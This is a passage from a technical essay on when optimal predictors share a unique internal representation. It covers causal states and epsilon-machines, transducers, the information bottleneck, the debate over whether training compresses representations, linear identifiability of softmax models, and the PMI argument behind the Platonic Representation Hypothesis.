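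The second theorem is that causal states are minimal, meaning that no equally good memory takes fewer bits on average to record. Suppose another memory groups histories from two different causal states together. Its forecast for that group is a mixture of two different distributions, and a mixture is more uncertain than its components are on average, so this memory forecasts worse. Every group in an equally good memory must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from histories of total probability zero. We can then compute the causal state from that memory, so the memory takes at least as many bits to record. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the average number of bits needed to record the causal state the statistical complexity of the process.

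Uniqueness is the third theorem. If an equally good rival R also takes as few bits as the causal state S, then each is a relabelling of the other. The proof writes the mutual information between them in two ways,

H(S) − H(S|R) = H(R) − H(R|S),

where H(S) is the number of bits needed to record S and H(S|R) the number still needed once R is known. H(S|R) is zero because R determines S, and H(S) equals H(R) by assumption. If these quantities are finite, H(R|S) must be zero too, so S determines R.

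The result depends on predicting the whole future. If two histories give the same probabilities for the next L outcomes but not for later ones, a memory that merges them forecasts those L outcomes just as well and takes fewer bits. The result can still apply to a predictor that only ever forecasts the next outcome, as language models do. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, show that if a memory is sufficient for the next outcome, and a fixed rule can update it from its old value and the new outcome alone, then it is sufficient for the whole future. This is because the probability of a longer sequence is a product of next-step probabilities, and each factor can be computed from the updated memory. The theorem doesn't apply to the coin predictor that stored only the number 1/2, because that predictor has no correct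 updating rule. It also doesn't cover a predictor that rereads the full record before each forecast, but then the record is part of the predictor's memory.

As with single forecasts, an optimal predictor can store more than the minimum and label its states in any way. But relabelling doesn't change the transitions, so any two minimal memories agree on which state follows which and how often. When each state consists of p numbers, one way to remove the freedom in labelling is to describe the state, as Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi do, by the expected values of at least 2p+1 randomly chosen functions of the next few outcomes. Under some regularity conditions, these values differ for any two states with probability one. Two predictors that both report these values would describe their states in the same coordinates.

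### Two hidden states, infinitely many causal states

The minimal memory can be much larger than the mechanism that produces the data. One example is a source with two hidden states, A and B, where an observer sees only the emitted digits. State A always emits 0, then stays or moves to B with equal chance. State B either emits 0 and stays, or emits 1 and returns to A, also with equal chance.

A 1 reveals that the source is now in A. Suppose n zeros follow. There is one way for the source to be in A still, which is to have stayed there at every step, and this has probability 1/2ⁿ. There are n ways for it to be in B, one for each step at which it could have moved, and each of them also has probability 1/2ⁿ. The odds are therefore n to 1 in favour of B. Since B emits a 1 half the time, the chance that the next digit is a 1 is

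n / (2(n+1)).

| Zeros since the last 1 | Probability of being in B | Chance of a 1 next | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 25% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 7.8% |

The chance of a 1 is different for every n, so there are infinitely many causal states, and no predictor with finitely many memory states is exactly optimal. A predictor that stops counting at a large n predicts almost as well. Long runs of zeros are rare, so the statistical complexity is still finite, at about 2.71 bits, but recording the source's own state takes only 1 bit.

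The probabilities in the second column form the predictor's belief state, its probability distribution over the hidden states given the past. Here the belief state and the number of zeros determine each other, so they carry the same information. But they are not linearly related, because as n goes 0, 1, 2, 3, the belief goes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. Two optimal predictors of this source can therefore both have minimal memories and still fail the linear test of sameness, as the count and the log-odds did for the coin.

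### Predicting and generating

The two-state source is a generative model of its own output, meaning a machine with hidden states that produces sequences with the right probabilities. It needs fewer states than any optimal predictor because its state does not have to be recoverable from the past. Someone who could see the hidden state would forecast better than an optimal predictor. The next digit is certain in state A and a fair coin flip in state B, so their average log loss would be 0.5 bits per digit, compared with 0.678 bits for the best possible forecast from past digits alone.

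*Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures* (Löhr, 2010) reports that people had often taken the ε-machine for the smallest generative model, although counterexamples had long been known. Löhr proves that it is the smallest within a narrower class, the machines whose current state and emitted symbol together determine the next state. The two-state source is outside this class, because it can emit a 0 from state A and move to either state.

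*Non-sufficient Memories That Are Sufficient for Prediction* (Löhr and Ay, 2012) proposes a notion of prediction that does not require a sufficient memory. The corresponding models are closely related to generative ones and can be substantially smaller than the ε-machine. The two-state source shows how a memory can be useful without being sufficient. Someone who has seen a 1 and then n zeros can simulate what comes next by drawing A with probability 1/(n+1) or B with probability n/(n+1), forgetting n, and running the source from the state they drew. The simulated continuations have exactly the right probabilities, although the simulator keeps only one bit. But that bit is not enough to work out the correct forecast, because if it is B, the chance of a 1 appears to be 1/2 whatever n was.

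Real data can also contradict the single bit. If the draw gave A, the next real digit could still be a 1, which A never emits. A system therefore needs to keep n while it is observing, and it can switch to the smaller memory only when it starts to simulate.

Feng and Meng find that generating can also take more memory than predicting if the generating machine is not allowed to sample a hidden state. They study sources with two hidden states in which every transition and every output has positive probability. Memory of order log(1/ε) bits is enough to predict anything about the future to accuracy ε, no matter how far ahead. But a machine whose state depends only on the symbols it has emitted needs order log(T/ε) bits to generate T symbols with a total error of ε, because it generates each symbol from a slightly wrong forecast and the errors add up. The dependence on T disappears if the machine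 samples a hidden state once from its belief distribution over hidden states and simulates the source from that state.

### Systems that respond to actions

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) extend the theory from predictors that only observe to agents whose actions affect what they see next. They ask how small a simulated world for testing AI agents can be without the agent being able to tell the difference. Their basic object is the transducer, a machine with a memory state. Given an action, it emits an outcome and moves to a new state, both with fixed probabilities. Without actions, a transducer is an ordinary generative model with hidden states.

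One way to shrink a transducer is to merge states that behave alike. Two states can merge if every action gives the same outcome probabilities in both, and if the same action and outcome then lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Merging never changes what the agent sees. But Rosas and colleagues note that it may not produce the smallest possible transducer, and they know of no general algorithm that builds the smallest one directly.

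Even the smallest machine may not be unique. Feng and Meng use the example of an alarm that depends on a hidden regime, quiet or busy. The regime persists from one step to the next with probability 4/5 and switches with probability 1/5. The alarm sounds with probability 1/10 in the quiet regime and 9/10 in the busy one. We can build two machines for it:

- One machine stores the regime that governs the next observation. Its two states sound the alarm with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.
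- The other stores the regime that governed the last observation, and decides whether to switch before it emits anything. Its two states sound the alarm with probabilities 0.26 and 0.74.

Both machines produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. Neither can have fewer states, since a one-state machine would produce alarms independent of each other. But relabelling the states of one machine can't turn it into the other, because their states have different alarm probabilities.

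The memory is unique again if the state can hold only information from the past. Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its state adds no information about future outcomes once the past is known. They prove that merging states that give the same forecasts in any predictive model always produces the same machine, the ε-transducer, up to relabelling. Each of its states is a group of histories, now made up of actions and outcomes, that give the same outcome probabilities under every possible sequence of future actions. In outline, the proof compares a state of a predictive model with any history that can lead to it. The state is enough to forecast the future and adds nothing to the history, so the two must give the same forecasts. Each state therefore matches exactly one group of histories, and merging the states that match the same group leaves the ε-transducer.

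Belief states are predictive, so the theorem applies to them whichever hidden machine they are about. For the alarm, let u be the probability that the busy regime governs the next observation, and v the probability that it governed the last one. Then u = 0.2 + 0.6v. Predictors that track u and v assume different hidden machines, but their memories are relabellings of each other, and in this case the relation is linear. Researchers had already found belief states of this kind inside trained transformers before the theorem appeared. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a predictor will do the merging.

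The ε-transducer can be very large, because even a world with finitely many hidden states can lead to infinitely many different beliefs. It can also be far smaller than the world it predicts. Rosas and colleagues describe a robot with a deck that has 13! possible orders, about 6.2 billion. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle, and it sees only the colour of the top card. They argue that the robot needs only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. Those counts are enough to predict the next card on the first pass through the deck, but after that the cards repeat in the same order, so an optimal predictor also has to remember the order of the colours. That still takes fewer than 17,000 states.

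The unique memory also depends on which actions the predictor has to allow for. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a hidden bit and two actions. One action replaces the bit with a fair coin flip, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent sees a noisy reading of the bit. Its belief about the bit should depend on how many more ones than zeros it has read since the last replacement. If it can leave the bit alone indefinitely, this difference can be any whole number, so the environment has infinitely many causal states. If instead a fixed controller chooses the actions and never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, there are at most three readings between replacements. Baltieri and colleagues show that the combined system of controller and environment then has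 only finitely many causal states. Two predictors of the same environment can therefore have different minimal memories if one has to predict the effects of arbitrary actions and the other only has to predict what happens under this controller.

### Models with negative weights

Another way to restore uniqueness is to allow a wider class of models. The two-state source above has a linear description. Let a and b be the weights on A and B. Each digit changes the weights by a fixed linear rule:

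- after a 0, (a, b) becomes (a/2, a/2 + b/2);
- after a 1, (a, b) becomes (b/2, 0).

We can find the probability of a sequence by starting from the initial weights, applying the rule for each digit in turn, and adding the two final numbers. Rosas and colleagues define a generalized transducer as any model of this linear form, with a matrix for each pair of action and outcome, and they allow its numbers to be negative. They show that a linear map can always shrink such a model if one state's probabilities for all future sequences are a weighted sum of those of the other states. Merging, by contrast, removes a state only if its probabilities are identical to another state's.

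The smallest models of this kind are unique up to an invertible linear map, by a standard argument. Each history gives a vector in the model. In a smallest model, these vectors span the whole space, since otherwise we could shrink the model to their span. Any two different vectors also give different forecasts for some future, since otherwise we could remove the direction in which they differ. Now take two smallest models of the same process. If a weighted sum of history vectors is zero in one model, the same weighted sum of forecasts is zero for every future, so the corresponding sum of vectors in the other model must also be zero. Sending each history's vector in one model to its vector in the other therefore defines a linear map, which is invertible because the same argument works in reverse.

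The two alarm machines illustrate the result. The matrix of switching probabilities converts the weights of one into the weights of the other, even though the machines are not relabellings of each other. The result does require the linear form. A predictor of the two-state source that stores the number of zeros is just as accurate, but its memory is not a linear function of the weights.

The weights in a linear model may not be probabilities. For the two-state source, we could describe every history by comparing it with two others, one in which a 1 has just occurred and one in which a 1 and then a 0 have just occurred. This model is as small as the original one. But after a 1 and two zeros, the weights on the two reference histories are −1/3 and 4/3. They give the right forecast, since −1/3 × 0 + 4/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, but −1/3 can't be the chance that the world is in some condition. We also can't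 simulate the model by following it from state to state, because we can't draw a state with probability −1/3. For this source, changing coordinates back to A and B makes the weights probabilities again. Rosas and colleagues note that for some systems no such change exists, and every model with ordinary probabilities needs more states than the smallest linear one.

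## Does compression make the representation unique?

Log loss does not penalize memory, so an optimal predictor of the coin may store the order of the tosses as well as the number of heads. One remedy is to add a penalty for every bit stored. The penalty removes detail that doesn't improve predictions, but it also removes some detail that improves them too little to offset the penalty. Equally good predictors may then differ in which useful details they drop.

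### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed choosing the representation R of an input X that minimizes

I(X;R) − β I(R;Y),

where Y is the outcome and β is a positive weight on prediction. The first term is the number of bits R holds about the input, and I(R;Y) is the number it holds about the outcome. R may be probabilistic: an input x leads to the value r, here called a message, with probability p(r|x).

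The method grew out of the theory of lossy compression, in which an engineer first chooses a distortion function (a score for how bad each error is) and then looks for the cheapest code with a tolerable average distortion. Tishby and colleagues objected that choosing the distortion function already decides which features of the input matter. In their method, the features that matter are those that help to predict Y. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives three equations:

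p(r|x) = p(r) · 2^(−β KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|r) )) / Z(x)

p(r) = Σ p(x) p(r|x), summed over the inputs x

p(y|r) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|r), summed over the inputs x

Z(x) makes the message probabilities for each input add up to one. Under the first equation, an input mostly leads to messages whose forecasts are close to its own outcome probabilities, and a larger β strengthens this tendency. The second equation gives the overall frequency of each message. The third sets a message's forecast to the average of the outcome probabilities of the inputs that produce it. The KL divergence comes out of the derivation and is not assumed in advance. Its average equals I(X;Y) − I(R;Y), the extra log loss from predicting with R instead of X, so the objective amounts to memory plus β times this extra loss.

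The first equation depends on the input only through p(y|x). HTT, THT and TTH imply the same probabilities for the next toss, so each message has the same probability for all three. With a penalty on memory at any finite β, a predictor therefore doesn't distinguish sequences that differ only in the order of the tosses. Of the 25 sufficient sortings of the eight sequences, this leaves only the sorting by count, though the predictor may use a coarser one that isn't sufficient.

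### Grouping the counts

A representation with a given amount of memory can hold only so much information about the outcome. Plotting this maximum against memory gives a trade-off curve that rises from zero and flattens once the representation is sufficient. The curve's slope at the solution for β is 1/β, so reducing memory there loses information about the outcome at a rate of 1/β bits per bit of memory.

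We can start with hard groupings, in which each count k always leads to the same message. These are the best ones at each cost:

| Groups of head counts | Memory (bits) | Information about the next toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| {0,1,2,3} | 0 | 0 |
| {0}, {1,2,3} | 0.811 | 0.091 |
| {0,1,2}, {3} | 0.811 | 0.091 |
| {0,1}, {2,3} | 1 | 0.119 |
| {0}, {1,2}, {3} | 1.5 | 0.139 |
| {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | 2 | 0.154 |

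Suppose the memory limit is 0.9 bits. Two groupings tie for best, one that separates only k = 0 and one that separates only k = 3. Neither predictor's message determines the other's. Their forecasts also differ, whereas optimal predictors without compression always agree. The first gives heads a probability of 0.2 after no heads and 0.6 otherwise, while the second gives 0.8 after three heads and 0.4 otherwise, so their forecasts are 0.2 apart after every sequence.

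### Probabilistic codes

The tie disappears if the code may be probabilistic. A predictor could record {0,1} or {2,3} with probability 0.811 and otherwise record a blank. This code would also retain 0.811 bits, but it would yield 0.096 bits instead of 0.091.

Solving the three equations gives an even better code. At β = 10 the solution has two messages, with forecasts of 0.678 and 0.322 for heads. After two heads, the true chance of heads is 0.6, which has a KL divergence of 0.020 bits from the first forecast and 0.235 bits from the second. The difference is 0.215 bits, so the odds in favour of the first message are 2^(10 × 0.215), or about 4.4 to 1.

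| Heads seen | Probability of the message that forecasts 0.678 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 0.989 |

This code uses 0.611 bits of memory and captures 0.094 bits of predictive information, so it uses less memory and predicts better than either of the tied groupings. At β = 10, the only other codes that do as well are copies with different labels or with a message split into several that have the same forecast. In this case compression picks out one representation, in the lenient sense of sameness that ignores labels.

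But the equations can have several solutions. A code that always sends the same message satisfies all three at every weight. For the coin, it is the best code up to β = 5, because any memory would raise the objective by more than the better prediction would lower it. At β = 10 it still satisfies the equations, but its objective is 0, which is worse than the −0.326 of the code in the table. Tishby and colleagues solve the equations by updating them in turn. They prove that this procedure converges, but add that the proof "does not imply uniqueness of the solution", because the function they minimize is convex in each set of probabilities separately and not in all of them together. If the procedure starts from the code that always sends the same message, it stays there.

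### When the weight on prediction grows

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) point out in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* that the bottleneck recovers the minimal sufficient grouping as β goes to infinity. When β is very large, even a tiny loss of prediction outweighs any saving in memory, so the best code predicts as well as possible and, among the codes that do, uses the least memory. If saving memory came first, the predictor would have a single state.

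For the coin, no code that reports the count without error is optimal at any finite weight. None of the forecasts involved is 0 or 1, so the KL divergences are finite, and the first equation then gives every message in use a positive probability after every count. So the best code at any finite weight is either constant or probabilistic.

Shalizi and Crutchfield call the choice of β *ad hoc*. They recommend the bottleneck for practical lossy compression, and causal states for describing the structure of a natural process. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, gives another reason for using the bottleneck, which is that most distributions "lack exact minimal sufficient statistics". However, with finitely many inputs and a fixed joint distribution, grouping inputs by their outcome probabilities always gives an exact minimal sufficient statistic, though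 for most distributions it isn't short.

### Labels and duplicate messages

Penalizing memory does not determine the labels, because the mutual information I(X;R) stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling. The penalty also does not rule out duplicate messages. A predictor could replace one message with two that have the same forecast and choose between them by a coin toss independent of the input. Recording the message would then take more bits, but I(X;R) would not change because the extra bits carry no information about the input.

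### Outcomes that the input determines

More serious ties arise when the input determines the outcome. Suppose the predictor has to report the number of heads in the three tosses it has already seen. Every bit it keeps about the count is a bit about the outcome, so the trade-off curve is a straight line of slope 1 until the predictor has kept all the information in the count. *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight* (Benger, Asoodeh and Chen, 2023) notes that the curve has this shape whenever the input determines the outcome.

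There are three ways to divide the four counts into two pairs: {0,1} and {2,3}, {0,2} and {1,3}, or {0,3} and {1,2}. Each division stores 1 bit and gives 1 bit of predictive information, and this time no probabilistic code can do better. But the message under one division gives no information about the message under another. Changing β doesn't single out one division, because the best code stores nothing when β is below 1 and the whole count when β is above 1, and all these codes tie when β equals 1.

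Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) wrote in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that the curve is strictly concave whenever the input does not completely determine the outcome, so each β selects a single point on it. Benger and colleagues found a counterexample in which the input is one of three or more equally likely symbols and the outcome is a noisy copy, with all the wrong symbols equally likely. Its curve begins with a straight segment. With three symbols and a copy that is right 80% of the time, I calculate that the segment extends to about 0.12 bits.

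On the straight stretch, the best code sends a blank with some probability and otherwise sends a noisy version of the symbol. All mixtures of the two are equally good at the same β, about 2.01 in this example. The mixtures need four messages for three symbols, so compressing further can require a larger set of messages.

### The Gaussian case

When input and outcome are jointly Gaussian, the bottleneck has an exact solution, in which the best code stores weighted sums of the input's coordinates plus Gaussian noise. Suppose the input has two independent coordinates, s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1. Each predicts its own part of the outcome, with squared correlations of 5/9 and 1/3. A coordinate is worth storing only when β exceeds one divided by its squared correlation. The best code therefore stores nothing up to β = 1.8, only s₁ between 1.8 and 3, and both coordinates above 3. Two predictors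 with β = 2 and β = 5 would each be optimal for its own β, but the first would have a one-dimensional representation and the second a two-dimensional one.

Fixing the weight still leaves a choice, as Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025) explain in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*. At β = 5, one optimal code stores

s₁ + noise of variance 1/4, and s₂ + noise of variance 1.

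Another stores

(2s₁ + s₂)/√5 and (2s₁ − s₂)/√5, each with independent noise of variance 2/5.

Both codes hold 1.66 bits about the input and the same amount about the outcome. An invertible linear map turns one code into the other, but no rotation can, because a unit change in s₁ moves the representation as far as a unit change in s₂ in the first code and twice as far in the second. The two codes are therefore the same by the linear test but not by the stricter one.

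Galstyan and colleagues suggest that physical constraints such as energy use might favour one of these codes. The first code's two components hold 1.16 and 0.50 bits about the input, which add up to 1.66. The second code's components hold about 0.90 bits each, and their sum is higher, at 1.81, because they overlap. A system whose energy use depends on the sum would use less energy with the first code. If a component's energy use rises steeply with the information it carries, the second code may use less because it divides the information more evenly.

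The best compression also depends on which outcome is being predicted. Galstyan and colleagues also study a lightly damped weight on a spring, pushed by random forces. Its present position and velocity are sufficient for predicting any later state. But a predictor that can store only one noisy number should store mostly position if it forecasts a short way ahead, and mostly velocity if it forecasts about half a period ahead.

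### Another way to charge for errors

The form of the objective also affects the code. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2020) swaps the two distributions inside the KL divergence. A message's forecast then comes from a geometric mean of its inputs' probabilities instead of an ordinary average. For the coin, the forecast probability of heads after a message that stands for zero or one head is 0.290 instead of 0.3.

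Piran and colleagues prove that the dual code splits into more messages at lower weights than the original. The constant code for the coin becomes unstable at a weight of about 3.8 under the dual objective, compared with 5 under the original. At a weight of 4.5, the best code therefore stores nothing under the original objective but something under the dual. In an example with five inputs and a yes-or-no outcome, Piran and colleagues found the two trade-off curves almost indistinguishable, although the codes split at different weights. Two systems can therefore look equally efficient on the curve even if they compress by different rules.

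### Does ordinary training compress?

Developers usually train networks to predict without penalizing them for how much information they store. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that training compresses the representation even without this penalty. They trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns, whose minimal sufficient grouping had 64 groups. Each network had up to seven hidden layers of 2 to 12 neurons, with the tanh activation function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each neuron's activation into 30 equal bins.

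Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In the first, shorter phase, the layers gained information about the label. In the second, they slowly lost information about the input and ended close to the bottleneck's theoretical curve. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each weight update from a small sample of the data. They believed the loss largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting. However, they inferred that a huge number of networks that differ in detail perform almost optimally, and that interpreting a single neuron is therefore "practically meaningless".

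Saxe and colleagues (2018) disputed all of this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the compression phase with tanh networks, but it disappeared when they switched to ReLU, a widely used activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This happens because, as a single neuron's incoming weight grows during training, tanh pushes nearly all its activations towards −1 or 1. They then fall into the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading out.

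Saxe and colleagues found the same compression when they computed each adjustment from the full data set, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. They also found that compression and good generalization could each occur without the other. As the original idea predicted, hidden layers did lose information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, but this happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase.

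The two sides also disagree about what they are measuring. A network without internal noise computes its activations exactly, so with continuous inputs its layers generally hold infinite information about the input. Researchers get a finite figure by sorting the activations into bins or adding noise to them, and neither step is part of the network. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function but hold different amounts of information once someone adds noise to their layers. The measured amount of compression therefore depends on the researcher's choice of bins or noise as well as on the network.

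The counterexamples refute the claim that deep networks in general go through a compression phase, though particular networks may still do so. Shwartz-Ziv, the first author of the 2017 paper, restated the two-phase account in a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. The thesis also studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which many information measures have exact formulas, and reported that compression helped these networks generalize. In 2023, the title of *To Compress or Not to Compress* still framed the matter as a question. I know of no later result that re-establishes the general claim, so anyone who wants a compressed representation would be wise to add the compression deliberately.

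### Learning first and compressing later

*What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, October 2026) shows that the compression can happen after training. If a representation F is sufficient, then for every value of the trade-off parameter β, some code that reads only F is as good as the best code that reads the whole input.

The proof takes any code for the full input and averages its message probabilities over all inputs with the same value of F, which gives a new code that depends only on F. Because F is sufficient, the averaging leaves the relation between message and outcome unchanged, and it can't increase the message's information about the input. For the coin, one predictor may store the full sequence and another the log-odds, but adding the right noise to either gives the two-message code for β = 10. Different sufficient representations can therefore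 be compressed into the same codes.

The right noise depends on the problem. In one of Tavakoli and Bose's examples, the input is a pair of independent signs, and the outcome is their product, reversed 10% of the time. The product is a sufficient representation. The best compressed code stores the product but reverses it with a probability that depends on β, about 5% at β = 2. Whenever β is high enough for the product to be worth storing, adding Gaussian noise to it instead is worse.

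If F is only nearly sufficient, the possible loss depends on F's deficit, ε = I(X;Y) − I(F;Y). Tavakoli and Bose prove an upper limit on the loss that holds at every weight. As ε shrinks, this limit falls roughly like √ε log(1/ε), much more slowly than ε itself.

They tested the idea on four sets of labelled images at eight weights from 2 to 200. They trained a network for log loss alone, froze it, and fitted a small compressor and a new output head for each weight. Averaged over data sets and weights, this method classified 65.6% of the images correctly, compared with 57.3% for networks trained separately at each weight with compression built in. Most of the advantage came at low weights, where compression is strong and many of the separately trained networks stored almost nothing. At high weights, where compression is weak, the separately trained networks had lower log loss.

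The theorem guarantees little about these networks. Tavakoli and Bose estimated a deficit of at most 0.036 bits for each data set, but their limit allows a loss of up to 0.85 bits even with a deficit that small. Their estimate is also a difference between two uncertain figures, so the true deficit could be larger.

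## When does prediction fix the geometry of a representation?

Relabelling a representation's values doesn't change how much information they carry, so distances and directions matter only if some later part of the predictor depends on them. In a neural network, that part is usually the output layer, which is too simple to decode every possible relabelling.

Suppose the output layer of a coin predictor can only multiply the stored number r by a weight a, add a constant b and apply the logistic function. Its forecasts are optimal only if ar + b equals the log-odds of heads, so r must be the log-odds, up to a change of scale and origin. Storing the count instead won't work, because the log-odds are not a linear function of the count.

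### Linear identifiability

Most classifiers and language models end in a layer of this kind, extended to many outcomes. The network computes a vector f(x) from the input x and holds another vector g(y) for each outcome y. Its forecast is

p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)·g(y′) ), summed over the possible outcomes y′,

where the dot stands for the inner product. This is the softmax model. Each outcome's log-probability is the inner product f(x)·g(y), minus a term that is the same for all outcomes of that input. In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the activations of the last layer, and g(y) is a list of weights for the token y (a word or piece of a word).

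Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that the forecasts of such a model determine f up to an invertible linear map, a property they call linear identifiability. The proof needs a diversity condition. If the vectors have M coordinates, there must be M pairs of outcomes whose differences g(y_A) − g(y_B) are linearly independent. This takes at least M + 1 outcomes, so a network with 100 coordinates that sorts pictures into ten classes fails the condition. A language model usually has enough outcomes, because it has many more tokens than coordinates.

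Let f, g and f′, g′ be two models with the same forecasts. In the ratio of the probabilities of two outcomes the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

(g(y_A) − g(y_B))·f(x) = (g′(y_A) − g′(y_B))·f′(x).

Now write this equation for M pairs of outcomes, with the differences as the rows of two matrices D and D′:

D f(x) = D′ f′(x) for every input x.

If D and D′ are both invertible, f′(x) = D′⁻¹D f(x). The matrix D′⁻¹D is the same for every input, so a single linear map converts one representation into the other.

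For a coin predictor with one coordinate, D is the difference between the number for heads and the number for tails, and f(x) is the log-odds divided by D. One network may store the log-odds and another may store −3 times the log-odds, but neither can store the count or the order of the tosses. Under the diversity condition, f(x) depends on the input only through the forecast, so HTT, THT and TTH must have the same vector. The final representation is then minimal sufficient, even though nothing in training penalizes memory.

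Roeder and colleagues built on earlier work on recovering hidden sources from mixed signals. They list BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the language models with the required form. In one illustration, they trained two small language models with two-dimensional representations on the same text. A fitted linear map brought one model's representations close to the other's.

### When the diversity condition fails

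The coin predictor could have a second coordinate that records the first toss. If the vectors for heads and tails differ only in the coordinate that multiplies the log-odds, this record never affects a forecast. Two outcomes give only one independent difference between vectors, so the diversity condition fails, and the final layer can retain information about the order of the tosses.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, worked out how much stays fixed in such cases. A model's input vectors span one space, and the differences between its outcome vectors span another. Projecting the second space onto the first gives a subspace, and any part of an input vector perpendicular to it has no effect on the forecasts. Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of this subspace the model's effective complexity. For the coin it is 1, however many coordinates the network has.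 They prove that two softmax models give the same forecasts exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their input vectors that lie in these subspaces, and a matching map relates their outcome vectors. The models may have different numbers of coordinates, and outside the subspaces their representations can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

This theorem bears on a well-known regularity in language models, where the step from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the subspace that affects forecasts, two such steps between outcome vectors are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of one pair's probabilities is the same multiple of the other pair's in every context. This condition depends only on the forecasts, so the steps are parallel either in all models with those forecasts or in none. However, researchers often see parallel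 steps in plots of the full vectors, where the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may satisfy the diversity condition, or that training is more likely to produce some of the equivalent models than others.

The guarantee also requires exactly equal forecasts, and it can fail when they are only nearly equal. A softmax model gives every possible text a positive probability, so it cannot exactly match a source that never produces some texts.

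### Earlier layers

Linear identifiability concerns only the vector that enters the output layer. Earlier layers feed into further nonlinear layers, so they can encode the same information in many different ways. A network that predicts coin flips could hold the full sequence of flips in one layer, the count of heads in the next and the log-odds of heads in the last.

Some guarantees also cover intermediate layers. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes architectures for which researchers extended identifiability layer by layer, and it presents the general case as a direction for research. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives an approximate version, in which intermediate representations agree up to a simple transformation and an error tolerance. The size of the tolerance depends on a condition on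 the function that maps the intermediate layer to the outputs, and equal forecasts alone do not ensure that this condition holds.

### Inner products that match co-occurrence

The softmax theorem compares models that predict the same outcomes from the same inputs, so it does not apply when one network takes only photographs as input and the other takes only text. Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis addresses this case.

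They imagine a world that is a sequence of discrete events. Each sense turns every event into an observation, such as an image or a sentence, and different events always give different observations. A learner receives positive pairs, which are observations close together in time, and negative pairs, drawn independently. It has to tell them apart using only the inner product f(a)·f(b). This is a form of contrastive learning. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a pair is positive are

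log [ P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + log (share of positive pairs / share of negative pairs),

where P(a,b) is the probability of a and b in a positive pair. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Its average over positive pairs is the ordinary mutual information. The second term is a constant, so an optimal learner's inner products equal PMI plus a constant.

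For example, suppose the world shows a spaniel a quarter of the time, a poodle a quarter of the time and a bus half the time. After either dog, the next scene is the same breed with probability 1/2, the other breed with probability 1/4 and a bus with probability 1/4. After a bus, it is another bus with probability 3/4 and each breed with probability 1/8. If successive scenes form the positive pairs, natural logarithms give these values:

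| Pair | PMI | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Same breed twice | 0.69 | 0 |
| Bus, bus | 0.41 | 0 |
| Spaniel, poodle | 0 | 1.18 |
| Either dog, bus | −0.69 | 1.58 |

The constant cancels in the squared distance between two vectors, which is PMI(a,a) + PMI(b,b) − 2 PMI(a,b). Renaming the events doesn't change these PMI values, so a learner that sees photographs and another that reads a distinct word for each scene must arrive at the same distances. Some combination of rotation, reflection and shift therefore converts one set of vectors into the other. This is stricter than linear identifiability because the same function f supplies both vectors in each inner product, whereas in the softmax model the outcome vectors can compensate for stretching the input vectors.

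Vectors with the required inner products may not exist. In the dog-and-bus world with equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the constant is zero and no vectors fit, but suitable vectors do exist if the share of positive pairs rises to 54%. In other worlds, no value of the constant works. For example, for a traffic light that mostly alternates between red and green, the formula gives a negative squared distance, which is impossible. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is smooth enough, a condition they call "somewhat strict". Even when the vectors exist, they may need nearly as many coordinates as there are kinds of event.

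*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a commentary on the argument, points out that a world model here means an embedding that reproduces this PMI table. The table covers only pairs of events. Two worlds can match on every pair of events but differ on triples, so learners can converge on this geometry without learning to predict longer sequences well.

### When the senses carry different information

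The hardest assumption to accept is that different events always give different observations. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They state that their proof strictly holds only when every sense preserves all the information about the event.

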